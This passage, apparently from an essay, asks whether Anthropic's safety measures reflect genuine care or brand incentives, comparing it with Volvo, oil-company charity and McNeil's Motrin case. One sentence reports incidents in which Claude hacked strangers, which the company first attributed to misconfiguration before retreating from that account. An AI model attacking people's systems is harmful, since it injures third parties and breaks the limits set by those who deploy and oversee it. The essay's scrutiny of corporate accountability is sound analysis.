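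However, a company that sells itself as the safe choice, as Volvo did, has reason to do all these things, and that motive could explain most of the list. It would make Anthropic's conduct fairly predictable on hazards that its customers, employees and regulators can see.

The list also mixes safety with charity. Its largest item may be a gift of 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5 percent of the whole company, the gift was worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation Huxiu gives. Such a gift may do a great deal of good, but it does not make a model safer. The oil companies' donations are a reason not to equate charity with safety.

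The best case against Anthropic comes from Calvin's own list. The company had signed computing deals worth $500 billion, and Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Anthropic had also written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration, an account it later retreated from. Amodei called the deals and Claude's development work ordinary business, but accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The letter is more revealing because it shows how Anthropic described its own product's failure when it had a reason to play it down. Anthropic did correct itself, which McNeil did not do over the Motrin purchases until regulators intervened.

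Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than the public realises. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) applies the same judgement to the November steps. The industrial cases support this view. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected Amodei to keep his word until the last few months before superintelligence, because breaking it sooner would waste the company's credibility for a small gain. If that is right, good behaviour before those months, however long it lasts, is weak evidence of how the company will behave during them.

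The closest AI parallel to PFOA in the tap water is probably how developers use unreleased models internally. Calvin complained that one of Anthropic's newer safety frameworks has no binding rules on this. The 14-day wait and the outside evaluators both address it directly. They were smaller sacrifices than the training delay and attracted less attention, but a company that kept them up when they became inconvenient would give much better evidence of care.
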